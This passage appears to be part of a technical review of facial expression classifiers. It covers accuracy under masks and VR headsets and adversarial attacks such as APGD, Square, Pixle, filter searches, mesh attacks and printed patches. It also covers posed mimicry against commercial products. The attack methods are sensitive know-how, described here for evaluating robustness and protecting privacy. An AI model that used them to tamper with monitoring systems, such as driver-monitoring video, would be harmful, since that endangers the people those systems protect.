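A mask hides all of the listed movements of disgust. Some creasing between the eyes stays visible, but it can look like the lowered brows of anger, and Castellano and colleagues cite research in which people mistook masked disgust for anger. Most of the movements of anger remain visible. Fear and surprise share raised brows and lids, and a mask hides the stretched lips that help to tell them apart. For sadness, only a small movement of the brows can still be seen.

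Hiding part of a face can cover the movements that distinguish other expressions from a neutral one, so those expressions can look neutral. When Castellano and colleagues tested a classifier on the upper part of masked faces, it labelled 51 of 95 negative expressions "neutral" and only 31 "negative". A classifier can therefore still recognise most neutral faces correctly, but its "neutral" label becomes less reliable.

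Experiments with people mostly fit this account. In *Face masks impair facial emotion recognition and induce specific emotion confusions*, Rinck, Primbs and colleagues (2022) found that participants recognised 68% of masked expressions and 88% of unmasked ones. Recognition fell most for disgust, followed by fear, surprise, sadness and happiness, while the losses for anger and neutral were not significant. But in *How facial masks alter the interaction of gaze direction, head orientation, and emotion recognition*, masks lowered recognition of sadness by about 30% and of anger by about 15%. The choice of photographs could explain some of the disagreement, because a mask hides more of an actor's anger when the actor shows it mainly with the lips than when the actor frowns.

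Marini, Ansani and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of facemasks on emotion recognition, trust attribution and re-identification*, found that median accuracy in recognizing emotions was 81% with standard masks and 93% with either transparent masks or no mask. The drop with standard masks therefore came from hiding the lower face rather than from the presence of a mask.

Movement in a hidden part of the face can also spread to visible parts, as when a smile pushes up the cheeks. In *Facial Expressions Analysis Under Occlusions Based on Specificities of Facial Motion Propagation*, Poux, Allaert and colleagues (2019) used this spread to recognise partly hidden expressions in video. They divided the face into 25 regions and measured how much each helped recognition. The lower face mattered most for almost every expression, but for anger it was the eyebrows.

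### The older dispute over eyes and mouth

Before 2018, researchers disagreed about whether covering the eyes or the mouth reduced accuracy more. Zhang, Verma and colleagues collected the results, nearly all from two sets of posed expressions: JAFFE, with 213 photographs of ten Japanese women, and Cohn-Kanade (CK), with 486 videos of 97 people. On JAFFE, one method lost 20.8 points of accuracy with the mouth covered and 3.2 with the eyes covered. Another lost 1.3 with the mouth covered and 7.9 with the eyes covered.

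The survey attributes the conflicting results mainly to differences between the systems, including how they prepared the images, which features they measured and whether their training included covered faces. The mix of expressions could also explain part of the conflict, as one method's results on CK show.

| Expression | Points lost, eyes covered | Points lost, mouth covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.7 | 12.0 |
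| Fear | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| Disgust | 12.6 | 9.0 |
| Surprise | 5.9 | 3.4 |

If a test set contained only anger and fear, in equal numbers, covering the mouth would lower this method's score by 8.9 points and covering the eyes would lower it by 1.6. If it contained only disgust and surprise, covering the eyes would lower the score by 9.3 points and covering the mouth by 6.2. Someone using the same software and dataset could therefore conclude that either the mouth or the eyes matter more. The results also depend on who is in the pictures, since the ten women who posed for JAFFE may share habits that other people lack. The size of the box matters too, because one that covers the eyebrows as well as the eyes hides much more of an angry face.

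Covering the nose did little harm. One method lost between 0.6 and 2.7 points per expression on CK, and the smallest loss was for disgust, even though people wrinkle their noses when disgusted. Covering only the nose leaves the mouth visible, while a mask hides both.

Drawn-on glasses lowered another method's score by 0.3 to 6.1 points, depending on the dataset and the version of the glasses. Covering a quarter of the face with random blocks lowered the same method's score by 20.3 points on CK and 32.4 on JAFFE. POSTER lost less than ten points with 30% of the face covered, which suggests that classifiers have improved, although the datasets differ.

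### Recent results on faces that were really covered

Some faces in RAF-DB, FERPlus and AffectNet were partly hidden in the original photographs. Researchers have collected these into separate test sets of 735, 605 and 682 images respectively, according to *LaCoVL-FER* (2026). Zhai and colleagues tested nine models on the occluded faces from RAF-DB. Their own model, which is built to cope with occlusion, scored 87.75%, compared with 87.02% for POSTER++ and 86.82% for POSTER.

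If this was the usual set of 735 images, POSTER++ mislabelled about 95 of them. It makes about 239 errors on the whole RAF-DB test set. The occluded quarter of the pictures would therefore account for two-fifths of its errors, and its accuracy on the rest would be about 93.8%. The covering may not explain all of the seven-point gap between the occluded pictures and the rest, since the occluded faces may include more of the difficult expressions. The team's own model beat POSTER++ by only about five pictures.

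The same paper introduced Occlu-FER, a dataset of faces partly hidden by objects or crowded by other faces, with 880 test images and eight labels. The nine models scored between 65.79% and 68.07%. These scores are well below those for RAF-DB, but POSTER's 66.82% is higher than the 62.05% it scored on ordinary AffectNet images with eight labels. Occlu-FER has no uncovered versions of the same faces, so the scores don't measure how much the covering lowered accuracy. Zhai and colleagues point out that the pictures include body gestures and surroundings, which may have helped one of the models.

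Hands raise a similar problem. People sometimes cover their mouths when they laugh or gasp, so a hand can be a clue to the expression, unlike a block pasted at random. These overall scores combine the results for hands and other objects, and for different expressions.

Studies of people wearing virtual-reality headsets report results for individual expressions. The headsets cover the eyes and brows but leave the mouth visible, the reverse of a mask. For *EmojiHeroVR*, Ortmann, Wang and Putzar (2024) filmed 37 people in headsets as they copied the expressions of emojis in a game. A classifier using pictures from cameras outside the headset labelled 69.84% of the test images correctly. *Unimodal and Multimodal Static Facial Expression Recognition for Virtual Reality Users* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, added measurements from infrared cameras inside the headset, and accuracy rose to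 80.42%. The next table gives F1 scores for five of the seven labels. The test set covers 378 posed expressions, 54 for each label, photographed from two angles.

| Expression | Outside cameras | Outside cameras and headset sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 49.1 | 68.0 |
| Disgust | 61.7 | 68.8 |
| Happiness | 77.2 | 88.7 |
| Neutral | 76.4 | 88.5 |
| Surprise | 86.1 | 85.9 |

With both the outside cameras and the sensors, fear scored 78.9 and sadness 82.8. Anger gained most from the sensors, as expected if the headset hides the lowered brows. Surprise gained nothing, probably because the outside cameras already captured the dropped jaw.

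In the headset study, Ortmann and colleagues also tested whether drawn-on coverings are a good substitute for real ones. They trained a classifier on AffectNet faces with black boxes over the eyes. It scored 64.10% on posed photographs from another set with the same kind of box, but only 34.73% on people in real headsets. A classifier trained without boxes scored about the same on the real headsets, at 35.45%. They conclude that the boxes were not realistic enough. That is plausible, but the people in the two tests also differed. Amateur actors had posed clear expressions for the photographs, while the players in headsets had about a second to copy each emoji.

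Two papers confirm that expressions remain difficult to classify when a headset covers part of the face. Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR via Fusion of Facial Images and EMG*, recorded 20 people as they responded to material chosen to elicit emotions. When tested on people outside the training data, classification from images of the lower face reached a macro F1 of 41%, which rose to 51% with the addition of sensors for muscle activity in the upper face. Some of the errors may have little to do with the headset, because people who feel an emotion often don't make the expected face. Deng, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Enhancing Facial Expression Recognition in Head-Mounted Displays with Synthetic Data*, add that headset cameras capture the face from angles that ordinary expression datasets lack.

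### People and classifiers on the same covered faces

Castellano and colleagues cropped FER-2013 images to the area around the eyes and asked 81 people to label a sample of them. They kept 277 images on which at least three of five people agreed. The table shows the percentage of each expression labelled correctly.

| Expression | Classifier, whole face | Classifier, eye area | People, eye area |
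|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 67 | 56 | 57 |
| Disgust | 67 | 52 | 32 |
| Fear | 54 | 48 | 17 |
| Happiness | 92 | 82 | 62 |
| Neutral | 74 | 61 | 55 |
| Sadness | 59 | 51 | 58 |
| Surprise | 84 | 75 | 62 |

Overall, people got 49% right and the classifier 63%. Cropping lowered the classifier's accuracy most for disgust, which matches the experiments with people in masks.

The classifier's 14-point lead over people is less impressive than it looks. Its figures are the same as those for its full test set of 3,333 images, which has a different mix of expressions. The people judged roughly equal numbers of each expression, and on that mix the classifier would score about 61%. Unlike the people, it had also trained on thousands of other FER-2013 labels, so it could have learned patterns in how the dataset was labelled. The people also saw less of the face than they would on a real mask wearer,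 because the crop began at the eyebrows and cut off the forehead.

In the headset study, people probably recognised expressions better than the classifier did. Three annotators recognised the intended expression in 71.87% of 2,590 images, close to the classifier's 69.84%. But the classifier's test left out many of the faces that people had misread, because the team had discarded every image in which fewer than two annotators recognised the intended expression.

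### Faces that drop out of the score

All of these accuracy figures apply only to faces the software has found. *Analysis of face detection, face landmarking, and face recognition performance with masked face images* (2022) reports that masks lowered detection accuracy by 24.3 percentage points for one detector and 20.7 for another. Errors in landmark positions nearly tripled with the first detector and nearly doubled with the second, so even a detected face may be badly aligned when it reaches the classifier.

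Software can fail to find a face even when nothing covers it. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added light noise to photographs in a test of software that identifies people, and Tencent's commercial service found no face in 48.9% of them.

Leaving out the faces that a detector misses can raise the reported accuracy, because those faces are often the hardest to label. Suppose 60 of 100 people have lightly covered faces, which a classifier labels with 80% accuracy, and 40 have heavily covered faces, which it labels with 40% accuracy. If the detector finds every face, accuracy is 64%. If it misses all the heavily covered ones, accuracy on the faces it finds rises to 80%, but only 48 of the 100 people get a correct label.

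Castellano and colleagues' results show the same effect on a smaller scale. They dropped 256 of the 3,589 original test images because the software could not find the facial landmarks. The classifier's 63.5% accuracy applies only to the remaining images, and counting the dropped ones as failures would lower it to 59%. Accuracy on people wearing real masks may be even lower, because the software looked for the landmarks before the team cropped the faces.

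## Can an image be altered on purpose to change the result?

Somebody who wants a wrong label can search for the particular change to an image that misleads the classifier. Unlike blur, noise or a mask, this change is chosen to exploit how the classifier works, and it may be too faint for people to notice. The woman in the café might alter a photograph this way before posting it, so that software can't label her expression. An intruder might alter the video from a driver-monitoring camera so that the system misses an angry driver.

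### What counts as an adversarial example

Let $x$ be an image and $F$ a classifier that labels it correctly. An adversarial example is an altered image

$$x^* = x + \delta \qquad \text{with} \qquad F(x^*) \neq F(x)$$

in which people still see the original expression. Baia, Biondi and colleagues (2022), in *Lie to Me*, distinguish two ways of limiting the change $\delta$. A restricted attack keeps its size within a budget $\varepsilon$:

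$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

Researchers commonly measure the size of a change in one of two ways. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the same limit allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them. An unrestricted attack may change the pixels by any amount, as long as the picture still looks natural. A sepia filter, for example, alters nearly every pixel a great deal, but the result doesn't look strange.

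Testers also have to check that an altered face still shows the same expression. An edit that raised the corners of the mouth might turn a neutral face into a happy one, and "happy" would then be the correct label. A small enough limit on how much the image can change rules out such edits, but requiring the image to look natural does not.

### Searching for the change

A gradient-based attack relies on the same calculation as training. During training, a program works out how each of the network's internal weights affects the loss $J$, a number that grows as the score for the correct label falls, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The attack leaves the weights alone. It works out how each pixel value affects the loss and adjusts the pixels to increase it. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

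$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, and every pixel value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$, whichever raises the loss.

Such small steps matter because there are so many of them. A 256-by-256 colour picture has 196,608 values. Suppose that "happy" leads "neutral" by 2 in the raw scores, and that moving any one value by one step on the 0-to-255 scale changes this lead by only 0.00002. If every value moves one step in the direction that reduces the lead, the lead falls by 3.9 and the label becomes "neutral". If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out and the lead typically changes by about 0.009.

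Real networks behave only roughly like this sum, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works this way and moves the picture back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. A refinement called APGD also adjusts its step size as it goes. All of these are white-box attacks, because they need access to the model's internals.

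A query-based attack needs only the classifier's outputs, which makes it a black-box attack. It repeatedly alters the picture, submits it to the classifier and keeps the changes that helped. The Square attack changes square patches of the picture, while Pixle rearranges pixels.

### Three attacks on RAF-DB

Dong and colleagues ran all three attacks on the same classifiers they had tested with noise and blur. The table gives accuracy on RAF-DB in per cent. The diffusion classifier ran in a faster mode that uses a single noise level, so its clean accuracy is about a percentage point lower than in the earlier tests.

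| Classifier | Clean | APGD | Pixle | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, label text | 89.18 | 72.33 | 87.06 | 82.72 |
| Diffusion, generic text | 87.81 | 65.97 | 84.35 | 82.72 |
| POSTER | 92.05 | 33.83 | 69.78 | 71.15 |
| POSTER++ | 92.21 | 26.11 | 72.46 | 71.09 |
| APViT | 91.98 | 16.46 | 38.62 | 69.62 |

The APGD attack caused the most errors in every model. Under it, APViT labelled about 505 of 3,068 pictures correctly, fewer than half as many as a program that always answered "happy" would. POSTER and POSTER++ also did worse than that program. The label-text version of the diffusion classifier still labelled about 2,219 pictures correctly.

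Many studies report an attack's success rate instead, meaning the share of correct labels that it turns into wrong ones. If $A_0$ is clean accuracy and $A_{\text{adv}}$ is accuracy after the attack, and the attack doesn't accidentally correct any mistakes, then

$$S = \frac{A_0 - A_{\text{adv}}}{A_0}$$

This gives APGD a success rate of 82% against APViT, 72% against POSTER++, 63% against POSTER and 19% against the label-text diffusion classifier.

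The APGD changes were tiny, limited to an $L_2$ norm of 0.5 with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 256-by-256 colour picture, a change of that size moves each value by about 0.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The mildest random noise in the team's other test was about 35 times as large by the same measure, yet it lowered APViT's accuracy by little more than one point. Testing a classifier with random noise therefore gives almost no indication of how it will handle a deliberately chosen change.

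Under Pixle, as under strong blur, APViT scores about what it would if it labelled every image "happy". It may default to that label whenever an image is badly disrupted, but checking this would require its prediction for each image.

### Is the diffusion classifier really harder to fool?

An attack can prove that a classifier is vulnerable but not that it is robust, because another attack might find changes that the first one missed. APGD found changes that misled APViT on most pictures, and a better attack could only find more. The diffusion classifier's 72.33% is the accuracy that remained after this particular attack, and another might lower it.

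The Square result is the weakest evidence in the table. Dong and colleagues allowed the attack only 50 queries, whereas tests of this kind often allow thousands. With so few attempts, a picture may keep its label only because the search ended early. The same is true for the conventional models, so their result of about 70% under Square is probably too favourable.

APGD has a different problem. It follows the gradient from a network's scores back to the pixels, which is straightforward in a conventional network because one pass computes all the scores. The diffusion classifier uses an encoder, random noise and a separate pass for each label, so an attack designed for it would have to calculate gradients through all of these stages. The attack would also need to make the noise harder to predict with the right description and easier with a wrong one, because that comparison decides the label.

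Randomness also makes the attack harder, because a change that works with one sample of noise may fail when the classifier draws another. The attack should therefore average its gradients over many samples, and over all the noise levels if the classifier combines several. Dong and colleagues don't report such an attack.

The gradient-based attack, APGD, did more damage to the diffusion classifier than either query-based attack, Square or Pixle. Query-based attacks often do better when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker, so this classifier's gradients carried at least some useful information. That favours the classifier, but it is only mild reassurance because the Square search was so short.

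Two more checks would help. The first is to raise the budget until accuracy falls to nearly zero. With a large enough budget, an attacker can replace the whole face, so if a classifier still scores well, that suggests the attack's search is failing. The second is to report results at several budgets. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* does this for object recognition by averaging accuracy over different attack strengths. The APGD test used only one budget, so it doesn't show whether the diffusion classifier would keep its lead at a slightly larger one.

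The diffusion classifier clearly resists three standard attacks better than its rivals do, but it is still unknown how it would fare against an attacker who had studied it. Earlier defences give reason for caution. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) recounts how an attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 showed many proposed defences to be ineffective.

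### Ordinary photo filters

Baia and colleagues set out to protect people's privacy with changes that look like everyday photo editing. They used ten filters modelled on Instagram's, which alter properties such as contrast, saturation and brightness. Each filter had an intensity and a strength $s$, which blends the filtered picture $x_f$ with the original:

$$x^* = (1-s)\,x + s\,x_f$$

Their program searched for a separate combination of filters for each photograph. An outer search started from ten random sequences of filters, mixed and mutated them, and kept the best over ten generations. An inner search tuned the settings of each sequence. The program favoured sequences that changed the label and kept the picture similar to the original. It used only the classifier's outputs, but it may have needed many of them. If every new sequence had its own inner search of three rounds with five variants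 each, the program would have made about 1,500 queries per photograph.

The team attacked MobileNetV2, a small network they had trained on AffectNet to choose among eight labels. They used 80 photographs that it had labelled correctly, ten for each label. Sequences of three filters changed the label of 73 photographs (91.25%), four filters changed 75 (93.75%) and five changed 77 (96.25%). The photographs whose labels did not change all showed fear or happiness.

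These success rates cover only pictures that the network classified correctly before they were altered, so comparing them with the accuracies in Dong and colleagues' table requires converting one or the other. Baia and colleagues report results for only one network. They also don't report how often randomly chosen filters would have changed the label, which would show how much the search contributed.

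It is also unclear how much the photographs changed. The team measured similarity with an index called SSIM, which equals 1 for identical images. They describe most of the scores as "remarkably low", with few above 0.3. SSIM scores that low would mean heavy distortion, yet the team presents them as a good result and describes the pictures as natural-looking. The team may have plotted one minus SSIM, which the program was designed to minimise. Ratings from people would have settled the question and shown whether they still saw the same expression.

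The particular wrong label matters to someone who wants privacy. More than half of the neutral faces were labelled "sadness", and more than half of the surprised faces were labelled "fear". A company could therefore record someone as sad after they filtered a neutral photograph to avoid being analysed.

### Moving points on a three-dimensional face

Some classifiers use the shape of the face, recorded as thousands of points in space, instead of a picture. An ordinary attack on such data moves points off the skin or into the open mouth, which can deform the expression itself. *ε-Mesh Attack* (Cengiz, Gülşen and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that keeps every point on the original surface.

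The surface is a mesh of small triangles, with one point at the centre of each. At every step the attack calculates the direction $g$ in which moving a point would most increase the loss. It then removes the part of $g$ that leads off the triangle, using the vector $n$ at right angles to it:

$$g_s = g - \frac{g \cdot n}{n \cdot n}\, n$$

If the point would still leave its triangle, the attack either pulls it back towards the centre until it meets an edge or moves it to the nearest place on the triangle. The second method worked better overall. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two networks before and after 250 steps using this method.

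| Dataset | DGCNN, before | DGCNN, after | PointNet, before | PointNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMA | 79.17 | 0.83 | 71.67 | 0 |
| Bosphorus | 69.04 | 0 | 60.71 | 7.14 |
| FaceWarehouse | 98.96 | 0 | 88.96 | 1.67 |

Ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to zero in all six cases, but it moved the points about 1.8 times as far as the surface attack did. The surface attack is therefore slightly less effective but distorts the shape of the face much less.

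Cengiz and colleagues report that the attack confused the two networks 99.72% and 97.06% of the time. Those figures are 100 minus the average accuracy after the attack, so they include faces that the networks had already labelled wrongly. PointNet had mislabelled 39% of the Bosphorus faces before the attack moved any points. The CoMA test set also contained only two people, and many of its labels are movements such as "mouth open" rather than emotions.

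The attack was white-box, and it moved the points after the sensor had recorded them. A person in front of a depth camera cannot move the points this way, because the camera determines where on the skin they fall.

### Attacking a classifier that one has never seen

A user who wants to protect a photograph seldom has access to the classifier that will analyse it. The user can instead build the adversarial example on a different model and hope that it also fools the classifier.

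In *SRED*, a thesis on monitoring drivers' emotions, Rubaiyat (2025) trained three networks on three datasets, some in the standard way and some with attention masking, which directed them to particular parts of the face. Adversarial examples made on attention-masked models transferred to MobileNetV2, lowering its accuracy on KDEF, a set of posed photographs, from 74.11% to 7.77%. Random guessing among the seven labels would score about 14%. The drop was this large when the two models had been trained in similar ways, which an attacker who knew nothing about the target could not count on.

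Low, Tanvy and colleagues (2022), in *AdverFacial*, tested whether a perturbation built on one network would also fool a network of a different design. They worked on micro-expressions, movements that last between a twenty-fifth and a fifth of a second and that some researchers regard as signs of concealed emotion. Their perturbation is universal, which means the same pattern works on many videos and a user would not have to search for a new one each time. On one dataset, patterns built on the networks STCNN and LEARNet fooled the network they were built on 69.50% and 68.02% of the time, respectively. The STCNN pattern fooled LEARNet 55.20% of the time, and the LEARNet pattern fooled STCNN 62.10% of the time. Both patterns were therefore less effective on the other network but still fooled it more than half the time. However, the test set held only about 41 videos, and both networks had been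 trained on the same collection.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), which studied other kinds of image, found that images altered to fool one classifier were more likely to fool another when the aim was any wrong label rather than a chosen one. Using several models to create the altered images helped with both aims. If the same holds for expressions, making an unknown classifier miss a smile should be easier than making it output "angry".

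Strong attacks that take many steps also tend to overfit to the design of the model they were built on, according to *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025). Randomly resizing and padding the picture at each step reduces this overfitting. *Ulixes* (2020), a study of software that identifies people, found that attacks transferred little or not at all between some models, and suggested that resizing could reduce transfer further. Expression classifiers also resize the face before scoring it.

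Saving an altered image can remove some of the changes. An ordinary image file stores pixel values as whole numbers, so rounding removes any change smaller than half a step. If an attack spread its changes as thinly as Dong and colleagues' budget allows, at 0.3 steps per value, most of them would be lost. To avoid this, the attack would have to concentrate its changes in fewer pixels.

### What would a camera pick up?

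A pattern that changes a classifier's result in an image file may fail once someone prints or wears it. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022) explains that faint changes across a whole picture are hard for a camera to capture. Physical attacks therefore tend to use something small and conspicuous, such as a sticker or patterned glasses.

The design also has to work when the person moves or the light changes. One method is to search for a change that raises the loss on average over many simulated views $t$:

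$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\,J(t(x+\delta),\,y)\,\big]$$

Each transformation $t$ might rotate, shrink or darken the image. In 2017, according to a textbook from eCampusOntario, researchers 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier classified as a rifle from almost every angle. Unlike the turtle, which keeps its shape, a sticker on someone's cheek stretches and shifts when they smile.

The most careful physical tests on faces concern identification. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues filmed 20 people with two cameras, varying the angle and lighting. The software identified them in 47.57% of frames without makeup, in 33.73% with random makeup and in 1.22% with makeup designed to mislead it. Without the random makeup as a control, one would have credited the design with the full drop of 46 points, about 14 of which random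 makeup accounts for. In *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022), five volunteers wore 3D-printed glasses and tried to reproduce the poses and lighting of a simulation.

Neither experiment shows whether such objects would mislead an expression classifier. Identification software has to recognise a person whether they smile or frown, so its designers want it to ignore the facial movements that an expression classifier measures. Patterned glasses may also cover the brows, so a wrong label could result from the hidden brows rather than the pattern.

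The available evidence does not settle whether a printed pattern can reliably mislead a current expression classifier. Baia and colleagues list an attack with printed eyeglass frames among the few earlier works on emotion recognition, but the frames were made to defeat face identification. Sayyafzadeh, Chi and Bernadin (2026), in *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches*, discuss emotion classifiers at length, but their experiments are mainly about identity, and they added their patches to image files. They cite earlier work in which patches changed the predicted emotion from "anger" to "happiness", and describe patches made with diffusion models as still "underexplored" for expression recognition.

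A convincing test could use Guetta and colleagues' design. Each participant would make the same expressions with a bare face, a random pattern and the designed pattern, recorded by the same cameras. Because nobody makes exactly the same face twice, annotators would have to label the recordings, preferably with the same area covered in every condition to hide the pattern. The researchers would also need to count separately the frames in which the software found no face, since those frames don't show whether the pattern affects the classifier.

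### Privacy and misuse

Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning Emotional-Blinded Face Representations* that people may want to keep their emotions private or prevent others from analysing their faces without consent. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) describes attacks on unauthorised emotion recognition as an "ally" of the user. The case for privacy holds whether or not the software can detect feelings, because a wrong inference from a correctly labelled frown can do as much harm as a right one if an employer believes it.

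*AuraMask* (2026) reports that hardly anyone regularly uses filters against face identification on the photographs they share, partly because the filters leave visible marks that spoil the picture. Baia and colleagues responded sensibly to this problem by choosing familiar filters, though their test was small.

*Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) considers an attacker who intercepts a video stream, or installs malware that alters it before it reaches the classifier. This may be easier than altering what the camera sees, because the attacker doesn't have to print anything or allow for changing light. The study assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model, as an insider might. Combining video with sound or text doesn't guarantee protection, because *USURP* found that altering a single input was enough to fool standard systems that combine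 several.

The same 2018 study describes a stealthy attack that aims to make the system mislabel one class and get everything else right. Overall accuracy would hardly reveal this. RAF-DB's test set contains 162 angry faces, so an attack that caused all of them to be mislabeled would lower overall accuracy by at most 5.3 points. A test for this kind of misuse has to score each expression separately.

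Alterations meant to protect privacy also have to work for longer. An intruder may need to mislead a system only once, but a photograph can stay online for years while classifiers change. Peña and colleagues cite research on pictures altered to hide a trait such as gender, in which a classifier trained on the altered pictures could detect the trait again. The same could happen with expressions, so a fair test of a privacy filter would include a classifier trained on filtered faces that its developer had collected and labelled.

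## Can people mislead a classifier with their own expressions?

Deliberate mimicry means producing an expression to get a particular label from an expression classifier, whatever one feels. The woman in the café, for example, can put on a smile. She doesn't need to alter an image file, use software or know anything about the network, and any camera can record the change because it is in her face.

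### Posing, hiding and covering up

People control their faces in different ways. They can pose an expression, on request or by choice, as when a photographer asks for a smile. They can hide a feeling by keeping a straight face, as when an angry employee looks neutral. They can also cover one feeling with the expression of another, as when an employee smiles at a rude customer.

In each case the classifier can label the visible expression correctly, so improving its accuracy wouldn't help. Higher accuracy might even make mimicry more reliable, because the label would match the faked expression more often.

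A posed expression can still match what a person feels. The woman in the café may be enjoying herself and still smile on purpose because her friend has raised a camera. Software that correctly classified her smile as posed would not have shown that she was unhappy.

Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang (2026) write in *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* that subtle involuntary movements can reveal an emotion someone is trying to hide. But a classifier trained on full expressions may well miss a faint movement under a broad smile.

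### Eight commercial products

Tests on posed faces give a rough idea of how often mimicry works, since they record whether software outputs the emotion that a person was trying to show. In *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) used 467 posed videos from the BU-4DFE database. A psychologist had asked 78 people to act out each of the six basic emotions, starting and ending with a neutral face. The researchers also used 470 videos from the UT-Dallas database, which show students reacting spontaneously to scenes from films and television.

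Fourteen people and eight products labelled all 937 videos.

| Labelled by | Correct, per cent |
|---|---|
| People | 72.5 |
| Facet (Emotient) | 61.9 |
| FaceReader (VicarVision) | 57.3 |
| EmotionRecognition (Neurodata Lab) | 56.8 |
| FaceAnalysis (Visage Technologies) | 55.1 |
| Cognitive Services (Microsoft) | 52.6 |
| Affdex (Affectiva) | 50.5 |
| EmotionalTracking (MorphCast) | 48.6 |
| FaceVideo (CrowdEmotion) | 48.4 |

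People could also answer "no/other emotion", which always counted as a mistake. The team counted whichever of the six emotions a product scored highest as its answer, so a product could still be right by luck when the expression was faint. The comparison therefore probably understates how much better people did than the products, although the human sample was small, with only fourteen volunteers from academic circles.

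On posed videos, the two best products came close to the human score. Most products did worse on spontaneous videos, but the size of that drop is hard to interpret because the spontaneous set contained 196 happy videos and only 13 fearful and 3 angry ones. A program that always answered "happy" would have scored 42% on that set, compared with 17% on the posed set. The spontaneous videos also had weaker labels, which recorded what the database's creators thought each student's face showed and had not been validated.

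The scoring method has a consequence for anyone trying to obtain a label. To choose one label for a whole video, the team converted the product's probability $p$ for an emotion in each frame into odds and added them up:

$$\text{total for an emotion} = \sum_{\text{frames}} \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Odds grow very fast as $p$ approaches one. Suppose a product gives "surprise" a probability of 0.8 in 100 frames. The odds are 4 in each frame, for a total of 400. Five frames with a probability of 0.99 for "happy" have odds of 99 each and total 495, so this rule labels the video "happy", even though the smile lasted a fifth of a second and the surprise lasted four seconds. Using the most common label across frames would give "surprise" instead.

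Dupré and colleagues warn that newer versions of the products may perform differently, and Facet left the market after Apple bought its maker. The scores are for software from about 2020, so a company can't use them to rank the products on sale today.

### Why textbook faces get their labels

*Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* (Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues, 2020) used much more video, drawn from nine databases of posed expressions and five of spontaneous ones. In the first of two experiments, 124 people each judged half of a sample of 162 videos, and the team ran Facet on the same sample. People and software were both right about 65% of the time, and both did better on posed videos. The paper reports that recognition ranged from 34% to 83% across the databases for the experiment as a whole, not for people alone.

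In the second experiment, the team ran Facet on all 3,812 videos of basic emotions. Facet correctly labelled 70% of the posed videos and 45% of the spontaneous ones. The databases differed greatly.

| Database | Type | Facet correct, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| ADFES | Posed | 97 |
| Cohn-Kanade | Posed | 97 |
| BU-4DFE | Posed | 68 |
| UT-Dallas | Spontaneous | 58 |
| DaFEx | Posed by actors | 52 |
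| GEMEP | Posed by actors | 34 |
| DynEmo | Spontaneous | 26 |

Two of these databases are the ones that Dupré and colleagues used. Facet's scores on them differ by only ten points, but its lead over a program that always answered "happy" shrinks from 51 points on BU-4DFE to about 16 on UT-Dallas. (This assumes that smiles are as common in the whole of UT-Dallas as in the half that Dupré's team tested.)

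Facet did worse on GEMEP's actors than on UT-Dallas's students, so posing alone doesn't explain the high scores. GEMEP's actors played out emotional scenarios, and viewers rated their expressions among the most natural in the study, whereas people in ADFES and Cohn-Kanade were told to produce a specific expression. How closely a face matched the textbook combination of action units explained about 26% of the variation in whether Facet labelled it correctly. Similarly, human viewers were more accurate on expressions that looked intense and less accurate on those that looked natural.

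A person is most likely to get a particular label by making a strong version of the textbook expression. Dupré and colleagues cite a test that Yitzhak and colleagues ran on CERT, the research software from which Facet developed. CERT recognised 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones, while people recognised 88% and 79%. Someone who felt mildly sad and showed it would have been much less likely to be labelled "sad" than someone who felt nothing and exaggerated a sad expression.

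Training on posed faces would produce this bias. If all the angry faces in a training set have deeply lowered brows and tight lips, the network learns to give "angry" a high score for that combination and has no examples of a slight frown. Testing on more posed faces then hides the weakness, because those faces are exaggerated in the same way. Cohn-Kanade may be an extreme case, because the laboratory that developed CERT had trained earlier detectors partly on Cohn-Kanade videos. The faces on which Facet scored 97% may therefore include some from its own training data. Classifiers trained on photographs from the web learn from a wider range of faces, but many people pose for those photographs too.

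Some of the gap has other causes. Spontaneous videos tended to show smaller faces and more head movement, and Facet was less accurate when the head tilted or moved. In three spontaneous databases, Facet also often labelled surprise and fear as happiness, with confusion rates between 50% and 91%. Some of those people may have smiled at something meant to startle them, in which case Facet's label matched the visible expression but counted as an error because it differed from the database's label.

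If the BU-4DFE result is treated as a test of mimicry, untrained people got the label they were aiming for in about two out of three attempts, without feedback from the software. Success depended heavily on the label. Facet recognised happiness more than half the time in every database, which helps a job applicant, who is more likely to want "happy" than "afraid". It recognised fear more than 70% of the time only in ADFES and Cohn-Kanade, and anger that often only in those two and one other.

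### Can software tell that an expression is posed?

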